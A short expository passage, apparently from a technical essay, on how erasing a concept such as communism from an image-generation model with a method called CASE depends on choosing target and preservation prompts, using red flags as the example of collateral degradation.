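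When people disagree about a concept, giving examples of it is harder than naming it. To erase communism with CASE, a developer would need prompts for the target and prompts for what to keep. If the prompts to keep include ordinary red flags, the operator E will preserve whatever Soviet flags share with them, but if those prompts are left out, E may degrade images of red flags in general.
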